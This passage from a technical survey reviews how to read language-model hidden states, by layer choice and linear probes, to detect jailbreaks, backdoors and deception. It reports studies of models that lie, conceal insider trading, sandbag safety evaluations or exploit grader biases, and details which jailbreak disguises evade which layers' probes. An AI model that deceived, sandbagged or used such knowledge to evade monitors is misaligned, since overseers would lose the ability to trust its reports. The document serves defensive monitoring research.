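Later work supports the broad division. Csordás and colleagues applied the logit lens to Llama 3.1 70B, ten times the size of the largest model in the earlier study, and found that its predictions started to converge on the final one around the middle layers. At about the same depth, the layers' updates switched from mostly cancelling what was already in the stream to mostly reinforcing it. They ran most of these measurements on only ten grade-school mathematics problems, so the position of the switch may differ for other text. *On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that late layers are also much more predictive in models that fill in masked tokens over several rounds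 instead of writing from left to right.

*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) gives more detail about the early layers, using the tuned lens on four models, including Llama-2-7B. In Pythia-6.9B, more than 75% of the top predictions after the first layer were among the ten most common tokens, such as "the", compared with 33% of the final predictions. Later layers changed almost 80% of these early predictions. Some of this may come from the lens rather than the model, because a translator trained to match the model's output will favour common tokens when the hidden state contains little information about that output. Gupta and colleagues ran ablations on the lens to address this.

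Their experiments with fixed answer options are more relevant to detection. When Pythia-6.9B answered multiple-choice questions, the tokens A, B, C and D all rose to the top of the ranking in the first half of the model, and the model chose between them later. When it classified the sentiment of a sentence, "positive" stayed ahead of "negative" on average until the last layer, whichever answer it eventually gave.

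To check this without the lens, the researchers copied a hidden state from a sentiment question into the same layer while the model was processing a multiple-choice question. The model still answered with a letter when they did this in an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they did it in a layer after the transition. If a chat model chooses between refusing and complying in the same way, a middle layer might show that the model could refuse, but not whether it will. That would be a reason to read late layers, but the experiments did not include refusals.

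### What reads the final state

In a standard decoder, the last layer's output at a position goes only to the unembedding matrix at that position, so it can influence the rest of the reply only through the choice of the next token. Later tokens can't attend to it, because attention in any layer reads the hidden states that enter that layer. In a 32-layer model, a later token's attention in layer 32 can read an earlier token's state after layer 31, but no layer reads that token's state after layer 32.

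The restriction is weaker for earlier layers. The output of layer 31 can reach later tokens through one round of attention, and the output of layer 29 through three.

This affects what the layers learn. Training changes a model's weights to reduce its prediction errors, and an error at a later token can influence what the model computes at an earlier one only through attention. Later tokens can't attend to the last layer's output, so no such signal reaches it. Suppose a model reading a prompt already represents that it will insert a security flaw 200 tokens later. If layer 20 stores this, later tokens can use it, so training may reward storing it. If layer 32, the last layer, stores it, only the next-token prediction can use it. This restriction also holds in reinforcement learning, which scores whole replies, because the last layer's output at a position still affects the score only through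 the token chosen there.

However, the lack of a reason to add information in the last layers isn't a reason to erase what is already there. The final state still contains whatever earlier layers wrote and later ones didn't cancel, so a plan stored at layer 20 may still be readable at layer 32. The evidence on erasure is mixed. Lad and colleagues' sharpening stage would remove features that interfere with the next-token prediction, but Csordás and colleagues found that updates in the second half of the layers mostly reinforce what is already in the stream.

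Csordás and colleagues also tested how much each layer matters for later tokens. They skipped a layer at every position up to a certain point in the text, then measured how the computation changed at the positions after that point. Skipping a layer in the second half made almost no difference at those later positions, even though these layers mattered as much as earlier ones for the current prediction. The exceptions were a few layers near the top, which cannot include the last layer because later positions never use its output.

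A hidden state can help predict later tokens even if the model didn't store information specifically for them. In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) contrast two explanations. In pre-caching, the model computes something irrelevant to the next token because it will be useful for later ones. In breadcrumbs, the features most useful for the next token happen to be useful for later ones too. They trained models while preventing errors at later tokens from affecting the computation at earlier ones, so training did not reward pre-caching. They found clear evidence of pre-caching on an artificial task designed for the purpose. On ordinary language, the results looked more like breadcrumbs, although pre-caching increased with model size.

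*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for Gemma 2, an open model from Google. The researchers trained linear maps from its residual stream to tokens up to five places further ahead. Features that scored higher on their measure of pre-caching contributed less to these maps than features that helped predict the next token.

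The final state can help a detector anticipate later tokens, but not reliably. If it strongly favours "Sorry", the reply will probably continue with "I can't help with that", so the detector can predict a refusal several tokens in advance. The final state is less informative when normal and abnormal replies start the same way, for example when a backdoored coding assistant writes twenty ordinary lines before the harmful one.

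Models with extra prediction heads are an exception to the argument. If developers train a model to predict the token after next, or later ones, from the same final state, training also adjusts the last layer to reduce errors on those tokens. This favours keeping information about them in that layer, at least as far ahead as the heads predict.

### An example with three coordinates

Suppose that a model's hidden states have three coordinates, that its vocabulary consists of "refuse" and "comply", and that it has no normalisation. The logit for "refuse" is coordinate one and the logit for "comply" is coordinate two. If the final state is (2, 1, 3), the gap between the logits is 2 − 1 = 1, and:

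p(refuse) = 1 / (1 + e⁻¹) ≈ 0.73

Coordinate three could be −3 or 300 and the probability would still be 0.73. A probe with weights (0, 0, 1) can read it directly. If coordinate three is high exactly when the prompt contains a backdoor trigger, the probe detects every trigger, even though none can be detected from the next-token probabilities.

Suppose the state before the last layer was (1, 1.5, 3), so the last layer added (1, −0.5, 0). Applying the logit lens to the earlier state gives "refuse" a probability of 0.38. The last layer then made "refuse" the more likely token and left the third coordinate unchanged. The computation at later tokens can use the 3 from the earlier state, but not the change made by the last layer.

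Normalisation gives coordinate three a slight effect on the output. Dividing (2, 1, 3) by its root mean square, about 2.16, reduces the gap to 0.46 and the probability of refusal to 0.61. If coordinate three were 30 instead of 3, the probability would fall to 0.51. Coordinate three can move the probability closer to 0.5, but it can't make "comply" the more likely answer.

A real model is unlikely to have a direction that no token uses. The unembedding matrix of the largest GPT-2 has 50,257 rows, one per token, and multiplies a vector of only 1,600 numbers. Some directions still affect the logits far more than others. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) analyses this using the matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly the matrix amplifies each of a set of perpendicular directions. A change along a direction with a tiny singular value barely affects the logits, but a probe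 can still give that direction a large weight.

The difference between the logits of any two tokens, such as "Sure" and "Sorry", depends on the normalised state's position along a single direction. Changes along the other 1,599 directions don't affect it.

A probe that works on the last layer may therefore be detecting which next token the model favours, or something that hardly affects the output. One way to tell which is to compare the probe with a simpler detector that uses only the probabilities of a few likely opening words. If the simpler detector does equally well, the probe adds little to what the output already shows.

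### The next token and the plan

A layer can be close to the next token without being close to a plan. The first word of a reply can be strong evidence of whether the model will refuse, but in the middle of a sentence the next token may be "of" or a comma. Gupta and colleagues found that function words and punctuation reach the top of the ranking of candidate tokens at earlier layers than nouns and verbs do. At such positions the last layer is still as close to the output, but the output is very weak evidence of what the model will do.

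*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* gives an example from Claude Sonnet 4.5. It uses a method called the Jacobian lens, which estimates how a small change to a hidden state would affect the model's words, both immediately and later, averaged over many contexts. The researchers asked the model to count to five and introspect deeply, but it only counted. In the intermediate layers, the lens ranked words such as "thoughts" and "consciousness" highly, along with "halfway" and "done", which tracked the model's progress through the task. In the final few layers, the predicted next token replaced these words.

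The method guarantees this result at the last layer, because the lens measures effects on the model's words and a change to the last state can affect only the next word. A probe might still have found "halfway" there. But the switch had already happened in the layers just below, whose states can still affect later tokens. This is evidence that the model's focus narrows to the next token before the architecture forces it to.

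## Last layers compared with middle layers

If the final layers specialise in predicting the next token, a detector for anything else might work better on earlier layers. Researchers can test this by training the same kind of classifier on every layer and comparing the scores. Classifiers trained on middle layers usually score highest when the task is to classify a text. The results for harmful prompts are mixed, and depend largely on whether the detector should recognise a kind of prompt or predict what the model is about to do.

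### Classifying text from different depths

*Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) compared layers on 32 tasks from the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark, a standard set of tasks such as classifying, clustering and reranking texts using one vector per text. The models included Pythia and Llama 3, which generate text from left to right; BERT, which fills in masked words; and Mamba, which replaces attention with another mechanism. On nearly every task, some intermediate layer did better than the last one. The average improvement ranged from 2% to 16%, and the best layer was often near the middle.

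This comparison is slightly unfair to the last layer, because it is compared with the best of dozens of others. If all 32 layers of a model were equally good and their scores differed only by independent random errors, some other layer would score higher than the last one 31 times out of 32. The effect is weaker in practice because neighbouring layers make similar errors. Luck can't explain a gap of 16%, but it could explain some of the narrow wins. Skean and colleagues also averaged each layer's score over all 32 tasks, and middle layers still scored higher. Luck matters less in that average, because the same layer has to do well across the whole collection.

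Their explanation relies on a measure of how widely a prompt's token vectors spread out. Let p(i) be the share of the vectors' total squared length that lies along direction i, where the directions are perpendicular and chosen as in principal component analysis, but without first subtracting the mean. The entropy is then:

S = −Σ p(i) · log p(i)

If four directions hold a quarter each, the entropy is log 4, and the vectors effectively occupy four directions. If one direction holds 97% and three others hold 1% each, the vectors effectively occupy about 1.2. In models that generate text from left to right, this entropy drops sharply in the middle layers, but it changes less in BERT. Skean and colleagues suggest that the middle layers discard noise but keep the information the tasks need.

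The drop in entropy is weaker evidence than the task scores. A single extremely long vector, such as the first token's in GPT-2's middle layers, can account for almost all of the total squared length. The entropy is then close to zero even if the other vectors are as varied as before.

### Depth and the place within a layer

Skean and colleagues varied only the depth, while Odonnat and colleagues also varied the extraction point inside the layer, which can help separate the effects of the two. Odonnat and colleagues tested nine Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models, with 1 to 12 billion parameters, on 24 text-classification tasks covering 31 languages. Their baseline, a probe on the residual stream after the last layer, averaged between 55.5% and 61.5% accuracy, depending on the model. The table gives the change from that baseline in percentage points.

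| Vector given to the probe | Range across the nine models | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream at 60% depth | −1.1 to +1.3 | +0.5 |
| Output of the second normalisation at 60% depth | +2.0 to +3.5 | +2.4 |
| Best layer and extraction point for each model, chosen on the test results | +2.0 to +4.1 | +2.9 |

Reading the residual stream at 60% depth instead of at the end improved detection by only half a point on average, and made it worse for the smallest Llama model. Switching to the normalised vector at the same depth added about two points, so most of the improvement there came from changing the extraction point. Depth still mattered, because in eight of the nine models the best layer of the residual stream did at least as well as the best extraction point in the last layer.

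The 2.4-point average gain is probably a slight overestimate, since Odonnat and colleagues chose 60% depth after seeing which depths did best. The best depth was around 70% for the Qwen3 models and near 50% for the others. Using 60% depth throughout improved accuracy in only 78% of the 216 combinations of model and task. In the rest, the usual last-layer vector was at least as good.

The normalised vector may have done better partly because Odonnat and colleagues averaged the vectors over a whole text, and normalisation stops a few long vectors from dominating the average. The normalisation's learned weights also rescale the coordinates, which affects a probe that penalises large weights. A detector that reads a single token and standardises every coordinate already avoids both problems, so it might gain less from using the normalised vector.

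### What the model represents and what it outputs

A language model may output something other than what it represents as true, which is a difficulty for detecting false answers but not for classifying topics. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) introduced the design that Johnston and colleagues later used, in which the model answers correctly for Alice and follows a faulty rule for Bob. Mallen and colleagues fine-tuned eight base models separately on each of 12 datasets, which gave them 96 models to probe.

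The researchers trained probes only on Alice's prompts, to predict whether Alice would label a statement true. A probe could do this using a direction in the hidden states that tracks whether the statement is correct, or one that tracks whether the model is about to output "true". These nearly always agree on Alice's prompts, so the training data doesn't favour either direction. They differ on Bob's prompts, which let the researchers see which direction each probe had learned.

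Probes in the middle layers usually kept tracking the correct answer, but those in later layers sometimes tracked the model's output instead, and their performance on Bob's prompts became harder to predict. The last layer still encoded the correct answer. When Mallen and colleagues trained a probe there on Bob's prompts with correct labels, it reached an AUROC of about 0.86, compared with 0.87 for Alice's prompts. The problem in the later layers was therefore that training a probe only on Alice's prompts could select the wrong direction.

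The change from Alice to Bob caused this problem. When Mallen and colleagues changed the difficulty alone, by training probes on the easiest quarter of the questions and testing them on the hardest quarter, performance fell only slightly.

Their solution was the earliest-informative-layer rule. It calls layer ℓ informative if:

AUROC(ℓ) − 0.5 ≥ 0.95 · (AUROC_max − 0.5)

Both values come from validation data of the same kind as the training data, and AUROC_max is the highest value for any layer. Subtracting 0.5 makes the rule compare improvements over guessing. If the best layer reaches 0.96, a layer needs at least 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.46 = 0.937 to qualify. The researcher uses the earliest layer that qualifies, or the middle layer if none does, which can happen only when every probe does worse than guessing.

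With layers chosen this way, the best probing method trained on Alice's easy questions reached an AUROC of 0.79 on Bob's hard questions. A probe trained to reproduce Bob's answers scored 0.53 against the truth, and one trained on the correct answers for Alice scored 0.87. The rule needs no examples of untruthful behaviour, which an operator may not have. But it assumes that probes copy the output only in later layers. Mallen and colleagues observed this in models that switched between two ways of answering based on a single name, and it might not hold for a model that learned to mislead in some other way.

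The Jacobian lens also finds unspoken concepts mainly in the middle layers. According to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, its readings are noisy in roughly the first third of the model and switch to the next token near the end. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, likewise place these concepts in a band of intermediate layers. Some of the readings would interest an operator looking for abnormal behaviour. In a model that researchers had trained to exploit biases in its graders, the lens ranked "reward" and "bias" highly. In another that tended to write malicious code, it ranked "secretly" and "trick" highly. To turn such readings into a detector, someone would still have to measure how often these words rank highly when a model behaves normally.

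### Harmful prompts and jailbreaks

The evidence on safety signals doesn't point to a single best depth. *Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition* (Liu, He and colleagues, USENIX Security 2026) trained a small neural-network probe on the last prompt token's state at every layer. The harmful examples were 1,000 descriptions of sexually explicit images, and the harmless ones were 1,000 descriptions, written by an OpenAI model, of pleasant scenes at home.

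In Qwen3-4B, the probes could barely separate the two groups at the embedding. Their scores jumped at the first layer, generally kept improving with depth and became nearly perfect in the deeper layers. Liu and colleagues nevertheless recommend intermediate layers, roughly 50% to 70% of the way through the model, where they often found AUROCs above 0.9 across several model families. Both results can be true if performance is high from the middle onwards. The jump at the first layer suggests that the task was easy. One round of attention is unlikely to be enough to recognise harmful intent, so the early probes probably relied on vocabulary or style.

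Detection differed more between layers when Liu and colleagues disguised the harmful prompts. They added harmless-sounding text before or after a request, such as a statement that the content was fictional. In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B, text placed before the request mainly hurt detection in the deeper layers, while text placed after it mainly hurt detection in the middle ones. In Qwen3-4B, probes on the early layers still detected prompts that began with the fictional label, but probes on the final layers missed most of them. Overall, rewordings that changed a prompt's framing reduced the model's refusals by 41%, but the performance of middle-layer probes by only 6%.

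Since different disguises fooled different layers, Liu and colleagues built a detector that combines several layers. They selected the layers as follows:

1. Train a probe on each layer and keep the layers whose AUROC exceeds a threshold.
2. Record how strongly each remaining layer's probe responds to each type of disguise.
3. Starting with the layer that has the highest AUROC, add layers one at a time, skipping any whose pattern of responses is too similar to that of a layer already in the set.
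4. Join the hidden states of the selected layers and train one classifier on the result.

The procedure chose between five and eight layers per model. For Llama 3.1 8B, it chose layers 1, 6, 9, 11 and 20 out of 32. In four of the six models, it chose no layer beyond 75% of the depth, and it never chose the last layer. Using a less suitable group of layers lowered accuracy only from 93.2% to 90.3%.

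The combined detector was at least 88% accurate on three sets of explicit or otherwise harmful prompts, but it did much worse on a set of tweets and other texts that differed more from its training data. For Qwen3-4B, it had an accuracy of 84% on that set but an AUROC of only 0.60. The precision and recall that Liu and colleagues report imply that about 84% of the texts were harmful and that the detector flagged nearly all the harmless ones too, so flagging everything would have been just as accurate. In the main results for the other five models, the AUROC on this set was between 0.71 and 0.78. Combining layers didn't compensate for training data that covered only one kind of harm.

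*Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* is a layer-by-layer study of real jailbreak prompts, mostly role-playing instructions and explicit orders to ignore safety rules. The eight models studied are three base models without chat training, three instruction-tuned models, one instruction-tuned model with its refusals removed, and a version of Mamba. For each layer, the researchers arranged the hidden states in a three-way table of prompts, token positions and coordinates, and approximated the table as a sum of 20 simple patterns. They described each prompt by 20 numbers, one for the strength of each pattern in that prompt. A classifier used these numbers to separate jailbreaks from ordinary prompts.

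In all eight models, the two kinds of prompt became reliably separable in early layers. This included the base models, which had no training in refusing requests, so the classifiers didn't need a conflict between a request and the model's safety training. They could have relied on the jailbreaks' unusual wording, which would be available soon after the embedding. In Mamba, separation started early and increased with depth.

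The researchers also tried skipping the layers that gave a strong jailbreak signal, using the model without refusals. This stopped 78 of 100 jailbreaks and disrupted 6 of 100 ordinary prompts. These results don't establish that jailbreaks work through those layers. The method skips layers only when a classifier flags them, and the researchers counted a jailbreak as stopped if the reply was truncated or incoherent, so a good classifier attached to any mechanism that breaks the model's output could produce similar numbers. Showing that the flagged layers are special would require skipping the same number of other layers on the same prompts and comparing the results.

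### The case for the last layers

The text-classification studies are a poor guide to whether a model is about to do something abnormal. A model can continue a book review even if "this is a book review" is hard to read from its last layer. But if a refusal is to start at the next token, the decision to refuse has to affect that token. The decision may also form only in the late layers, if Gupta and colleagues' results extend to refusals.

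A late probe that copies the model's output, as in Mallen and colleagues' result, is unsuitable for finding out what is true but useful for predicting what the model will say. A monitor for dishonesty might combine it with a middle-layer probe that estimates the truth, and flag an answer when the two disagree.

Liu and colleagues made a similar measurement for disguised prompts in Qwen2.5-7B, comparing the hidden state of a harmful prompt with that of the same request in disguise. For disguises that changed the framing, the cosine similarity was about 0.7 to 0.8 in the early layers, stayed fairly stable through the middle layers and fell below 0.6 after layer 25 of 28. They interpret this drop as the point where the model abandons its refusal. A more cautious interpretation is that the last layers represent the next token, and the disguised prompt leads to a different one. Under either interpretation,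 the last layers reflect a change in the coming output more clearly than the middle layers do.

What a model is trained to do may also affect which layers work best. Odonnat and colleagues probed a vision model before and after fine-tuning it on the classification task. Before fine-tuning, intermediate layers did best when the new images differed a lot from the original training images. After fine-tuning, accuracy rose steadily towards the final layers. Developers train chat models to refuse some requests, so refusal may be easier to detect in a chat model's last layers than a topic the model wasn't trained to recognise. This is only an analogy, because the experiment tested image classification.

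Saglam, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) separated abstracts from different sciences in *Large Language Models Encode Semantics in Low-Dimensional Linear Subspaces* and found that deeper layers can help even with topics. This result and the Qwen3-4B curve make it hard to argue that the last layers are generally poor. They seem to be a reasonable default for predicting immediate output, but a risky one for detecting disguised prompts or false answers.

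The two jailbreak studies can't show which depth best predicts behaviour, because both label only the prompts. A more direct test would be to collect many replies to the same set of jailbreaks, label each reply as a refusal or compliance, and train probes at every depth to predict the label. To be useful, a late probe would have to beat a simple detector based on the probabilities of the reply's first few words, and a middle probe would have to do more than recognise that the prompt is a jailbreak.

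### Choosing layers on validation data

The best depth depends on the model and the task, so it is safer to choose layers by experiment. The experiment should include a validation set that differs from the training data in a way the detector is likely to encounter. For a jailbreak detector, this set could contain a family of attacks missing from the training data and harmless prompts from a new source.

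Odonnat and colleagues found that the best layer can change when the input data shifts. They trained image classifiers on ordinary photographs and tested them on versions with blur, noise, snow or altered contrast. As the corruption got worse, the best layer moved earlier. A layer chosen using only clean images would have been too deep for the corrupted ones. The study doesn't include the same test for language models.

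The following procedure extends Mallen and colleagues' rule to cases where some shifted data is available:

1. Decide what the label means and when the detector must act, since this determines which tokens it can read.
2. Divide the data into a training set, a validation set of the same kind, a shifted validation set and a final test set. Keep variations of the same attack in the same set, or the detector may only have to recognise a template it has already seen. The final test should include another shift that plays no part in the choice.
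3. List the candidates before looking at any scores. A reasonable list would include the residual stream at 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the depth, the second normalisation's output at 60%, and the last four layers joined together. Add the simple detector based on the first few words as a baseline. A cheap ranking, such as the one Zhou and colleagues use, can shorten a longer list, provided it uses only training data.
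4. Train the same kind of detector on each candidate, and tune the penalty on large weights separately for each one.
5. Discard the candidates that fail the 95% rule on the ordinary validation set. Among the rest, choose the one that does best on the shifted set. If there are several shifts, compare the candidates by their worst result.
6. Set the threshold on normal examples from the ordinary validation set, then measure both error rates on the shifted set without changing it.
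7. Run the chosen detector on the final test set once.

Suppose the AUROCs of four candidates are as follows (the numbers are invented):

| Candidate | Ordinary validation set | Shifted validation set |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream, 25% depth | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Residual stream, 50% depth | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| Second normalisation output, 60% depth | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| Residual stream, last layer | 0.98 | 0.79 |

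Someone using only the ordinary set would choose the last layer. The 95% rule sets the cutoff at 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.48 = 0.956, which excludes only the first candidate. Mallen and colleagues' original rule would then give 50% depth, the earliest that qualifies. On the shifted set, the normalisation output at 60% depth does best.

The sixth step is necessary because the AUROC can be good even when the threshold is bad. If a new source of harmless prompts raises every score by the same amount, including those of the abnormal prompts, the ranking and the AUROC stay the same. But the fixed threshold now flags many more harmless prompts, and an operator would notice the problem only through these false alarms.

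Small differences on the shifted set shouldn't decide the choice. If the set has 200 abnormal examples and a detector catches 80% of them, the standard error of that rate is nearly three percentage points. When two candidates' rates differ by only about that much, it makes sense to prefer the one whose neighbouring layers also do well, since a single good layer among worse ones is more likely to be luck. Fine-tuning can change which depth works best, as it did in the vision model, so the operator should repeat the comparison whenever the model changes.

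## Reading a concept along one direction

A hidden state has thousands of coordinates, but an operator needs one number to compare with a threshold. The simplest way to get that number is to choose a direction in hidden-state space and measure how far along it each state lies. Researchers find the direction by comparing the model's states on two sets of examples, so it can capture any difference between the sets.

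### Linear artificial tomography

Zou and colleagues call their method linear artificial tomography (LAT), by analogy with brain scans. To find a direction for honesty at one layer, they:

1. take a set of true statements and enter each one as the model's reply to two prompts, one telling the model to be honest and the other telling it to be dishonest;
2. record the hidden state at each token of both replies;
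3. subtract the state under the dishonest prompt from the state under the honest one, token by token, and reverse the sign of every second difference;
4. apply principal component analysis to the differences and keep the first component, which they call the reading vector v;
5. score any new hidden state h by the dot product v · h.

The two replies in a pair are identical word for word, so only the instruction can cause the difference between their states. Subtracting one state from the other removes most of what the statement contributes, such as whether it is about whales or chemistry.

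The third step reverses signs because principal component analysis normally begins by subtracting the average. If every difference pointed from dishonest to honest, this would remove what the differences have in common. With half the signs reversed, the average is close to zero, and the shared direction shows up as the direction of greatest variation.

To read a concept such as truthfulness, rather than a function such as lying, Zou and colleagues show the model one text at a time and ask how much of the concept the text contains. They record the model's state at the last token, just before it would answer. Leaving out the question greatly reduced accuracy in a test on how desirable different scenarios are.

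LAT typically needs 5 to 128 examples, and it can find a direction without labels. But v and −v fit the differences equally well, so someone has to decide which one points towards "honest". In one truthfulness experiment, the researchers used 25 labelled examples to choose the sign and the best layer.

### Difference of means and logistic regression

With labelled examples, researchers can use a more direct method. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, test several, including the two most common. The difference of means is the average deceptive state minus the average honest one:

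w = μ(deceptive) − μ(honest), with score w · h

Logistic regression is the linear probe from the first section with an added offset b:

p(deceptive) = σ(w · h + b)

Suppose that hidden states have two coordinates and that three statements give the following states:

| Statement | Honest prompt | Dishonest prompt | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0) | (2, 1) | (2, 1) |
| 2 | (2, 2) | (4, 3) | (2, 1) |
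| 3 | (4, 4) | (6, 5) | (2, 1) |

The average honest state is (2, 2) and the average dishonest state is (4, 3), so the difference of means is w = (2, 1). LAT finds the same direction, scaled to length 1. Using w, the honest states score 0, 6 and 12, and the dishonest ones score 5, 11 and 17. The dishonest state scores higher in six of the nine pairings, so the AUROC is only 0.67. Pairing cancelled the effect of the statement when we computed the direction, but a single reply's score still includes that effect.

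Logistic regression can do better here because it accounts for how the coordinates vary together. The weights (4, −4) with b = −2 give every honest state a 0.12 probability of being dishonest and every dishonest state 0.88, and training with a light penalty on large weights produces a direction close to this one. Suppose a new honest reply has the state (5, 5). The difference of means scores it 2 × 5 + 5 = 15, well above the midpoint between the two averages (8.5), and wrongly flags it. Logistic regression computes 4 × 5 − 4 × 5 − 2 = −2, which again gives a probability of 0.12.

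This advantage can disappear in a real model, where thousands of coordinates make overfitting likely. A direction that predicts well may also have little to do with how the model works. Zou and colleagues compared methods for finding a direction in LLaMA-2-Chat-13B that represents how desirable a scenario is. They measured how well each direction predicted the label, how much adding it to the hidden states changed the model's text, and how much removing it reduced accuracy. Logistic regression predicted best, but adding its direction barely changed the text. The difference of means did best overall.

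The two-coordinate example suggests a possible reason. Telling the model to be dishonest moves its state by (2, 1), while the logistic weights point along (1, −1), about 72 degrees away. Moving a state along the logistic direction raises its score but does not take it where the instruction would.

### The original lie detector

Zou and colleagues' honesty vector distinguished held-out examples of the two instructions with over 90% accuracy. They turned it into a lie detector by negating the honesty score and summing it over the middle 20 layers at each token. They chose these layers because reading worked best there. The best-known lie detector in representation engineering therefore doesn't use the last layers.

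They then looked at replies where the prompt gave the model a reason to lie without telling it to. Scans of every layer of Vicuna-33B-Uncensored, over the first 40 tokens of the reply, showed much more dishonest activity when the model denied killing someone than when it admitted to copying homework. The detector also responded to invented facts and misleading statements. These are demonstrations on selected conversations, with no AUROC or false-positive rate reported.

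One of them shows why a false alarm can be hard to define. In the exam scenario described earlier, the model says it would admit to its D−. But at the token for the grade, it gave D a probability of 39.8% and C 37.3%. If the software had sampled at random instead of taking the most likely token, the model would often have lied. A raised score at that token could therefore be a false alarm for this reply and still correctly indicate a risk of lying.

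### Deception probes on new kinds of lies

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research applied this idea in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025). They trained a logistic regression on simple facts paired with honest and dishonest instructions, then tested it on models that concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on safety evaluations. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues report in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) that the probe reached AUROCs above 0.96 on datasets of this kind.

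A year earlier, Anthropic's *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* had applied linear probes to sleeper agents, which are models with a backdoor that makes them misbehave when a trigger appears in their input. Because all the abnormal cases share a trigger, success there doesn't establish that a probe would catch deception that arises without a trigger.

Probes performed much worse in later tests on more varied lies. Natarajan and colleagues trained a probe with Apollo's default prompts on layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B and tested it on ten datasets. Its AUROC ranged from 0.374 to 0.984 and averaged 0.689. They then trained a separate probe on part of each dataset and tested it on the rest, and nine of these ten probes had an AUROC of at least 0.993. The hidden states therefore contained enough information to separate the lies, but the original direction didn't capture it.

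In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) looked for a better direction. They trained a probe on role-play at layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B, averaging the states over each reply. It scored 0.874 and 0.706 on two insider-trading datasets and 0.606 on deliberate underperformance. They then reduced the role-play states to their top 100 principal components and searched for a small subset that would transfer. With 8 to 15 components, a probe still trained only on role-play reached 0.929 on the harder insider-trading dataset and 0.832 on underperformance.

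That search used labels from the new datasets, so its result is an upper bound. Yoo and Skapars also tried a method that needs no such labels. They had a language model describe each component from the examples at its two extremes and judge whether the contrast would apply elsewhere. Keeping the 19 best-rated components raised the insider-trading score from 0.706 to 0.881, but raised the underperformance score only to 0.662.

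A direction can also transfer backwards. Moustafa and colleagues trained probes on labelled lies, including 1,000 examples from a collection called DolusChat, and tested them on four other kinds. Their logistic regression on Mistral-Small-3.1-24B gave these AUROCs:

| What the model lies about | 20% depth | 66% depth |
|---|---|---|
| Its own identity, when told to convince the user | 0.76 | 0.84 |
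| The user's gender, which fine-tuning taught it to keep secret | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| Answers to biosecurity and cybersecurity questions, in a harmful context | 0.64 | 0.31 |
| Whether it knows how to do something hazardous | 0.14 | 0.13 |

In the last row, honest replies usually scored as more deceptive than lies. Reversing the sign would turn 0.13 into 0.87, but it would also turn the 0.84 in the first row into 0.16. An operator who doesn't know which kind of lie to expect can't choose the sign. Neither depth is better in every row.

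These studies mostly report AUROC, which doesn't measure how many lies a probe would catch at a tolerable false-positive rate. Moustafa and colleagues also report the share of lies caught at a probability threshold of 0.5, and the two numbers together give a lower bound on the false-positive rate at that threshold. On the biosecurity and cybersecurity questions at 20% depth, the probe caught 96% of the lies with an AUROC of 0.64. If f is the false-positive rate at the 0.5 threshold, the ROC curve stays at or above 0.96 at all false-positive rates above f, so the area under it is at least 0.96 × (1 − f). Since that area is 0.64, f must be at least one third, which means the probe also flagged at least a third of the honest answers.

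### Why some directions transfer

A model may have a general representation of lying despite these failures. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue that a model has several truth directions, some general and some specific to one kind of truth. They trained probes at layer 33 of Llama-3.3-70B on five kinds of statement: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts about fictional worlds, and ethical claims. Probes trained on any one kind worked well on the other four, but failed when the model changed its answer to agree with the user (AUROC about 0.55). A single probe trained on all the datasets worked well on all of them, so a general direction existed even though the probes trained on one kind of truth hadn't found it.

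To explain which probes transfer, Ying and colleagues compare probe directions using a modified cosine similarity:

similarity(A, B) = (w_A · Σw_B) / √[(w_A · Σw_A)(w_B · Σw_B)]

Here w_A is the probe from the training domain, w_B is a probe trained on the test domain, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test states. The formula accounted for 98% of the variance in AUROC across pairs of datasets, compared with 56% for ordinary cosine similarity. This is not very surprising, because the formula is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. If probe A ranks the test cases much as a successful probe B does, it will also succeed. The formula can help explain a failure, but an operator can't use it as a warning about an unknown kind of lie, because computing w_B requires labelled examples of that kind.

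Training a model to be a chat assistant also changes the directions. In the base version of Llama-70B, probes trained on four of the truth types scored 0.74 on lies told to agree with the user, but in the chat version they scored 0.62. A probe may therefore need retraining after the developer fine-tunes the model, even if the probe's training data still looks adequate.

Natarajan and colleagues recommend training probes for the specific kind of deception an operator is worried about. They wrote instruction pairs for 16 kinds, such as bluffing, concealment and lying under pressure. Picking the best probe for each dataset raised the average AUROC from 0.689 to 0.797, but they chose the probes using the test results. The single probe that did best on validation data averaged 0.721. In a fairer check on synthetic data for each kind, the matching probe beat the default one for 12 of the 16.

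### The act or the prompt

The most serious objection to these probes is that they may detect talk about deception, role-play or the wording of the prompt rather than deception itself. The training data makes this likely. The pairs used to derive LAT's honesty vector contain only true statements under different instructions, so a direction that represented "the prompt mentions dishonesty" would separate them perfectly.

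Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, tested this on Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. A system prompt told the models to answer factual questions falsely, but they still answered correctly in 29% to 41% of cases. Kumar measured how well a probe distinguished the false answers, and separately the correct ones, from answers given under an honest prompt. For the 27B model, the AUROC was 1.000 for the false answers and 0.998 for the correct ones. The probe was therefore detecting the deceptive prompt, or perhaps an intention to deceive that the model didn't carry out.

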